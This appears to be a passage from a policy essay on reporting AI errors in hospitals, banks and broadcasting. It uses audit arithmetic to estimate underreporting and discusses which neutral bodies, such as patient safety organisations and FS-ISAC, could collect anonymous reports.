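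If the number of uses is known, a small audit can help estimate the share of failures that people report. Suppose a hospital audits 2,000 random notes, finds 40 serious errors and learns that staff had reported two of them, or 5%. If it has 50 reports in all, that share would suggest about 1,000 errors. This estimate is very rough, because two out of 40 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. The audit gives a better estimate of the failure rate, 40 in 2,000 or 2%. Reports are more useful for finding failures too rare to appear in the audit, and for warning hospitals months before the next one.

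The organisation that runs the reporting system should be able to recognise serious errors in the field, receive reports from competing companies and keep a reporter's name from anyone with the power to punish. A developer or vendor has too much interest in the results, and a single hospital or bank sees too few errors. That leaves professional and sector bodies, which could also use the reports to choose cases for their pooled tests. Not all of these bodies are neutral, however. A state bar that disciplines lawyers, as the FAA disciplines pilots, would do better to pay a university or law library to collect reports than to collect them itself.

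In American health care, patient safety organisations are the obvious choice because they already have legal protection and relationships with hospitals. They would need to add questions about the AI product, version and task to their forms, and publish anonymised warnings for hospitals that aren't members. Banks already share warnings about cyberattacks through an industry group, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which could also take reports of AI errors. When an assistant misquotes a broadcaster in public, journalists have less need for secrecy, so the European Broadcasting Union could collect such errors openly, using the categories in its toolkit.
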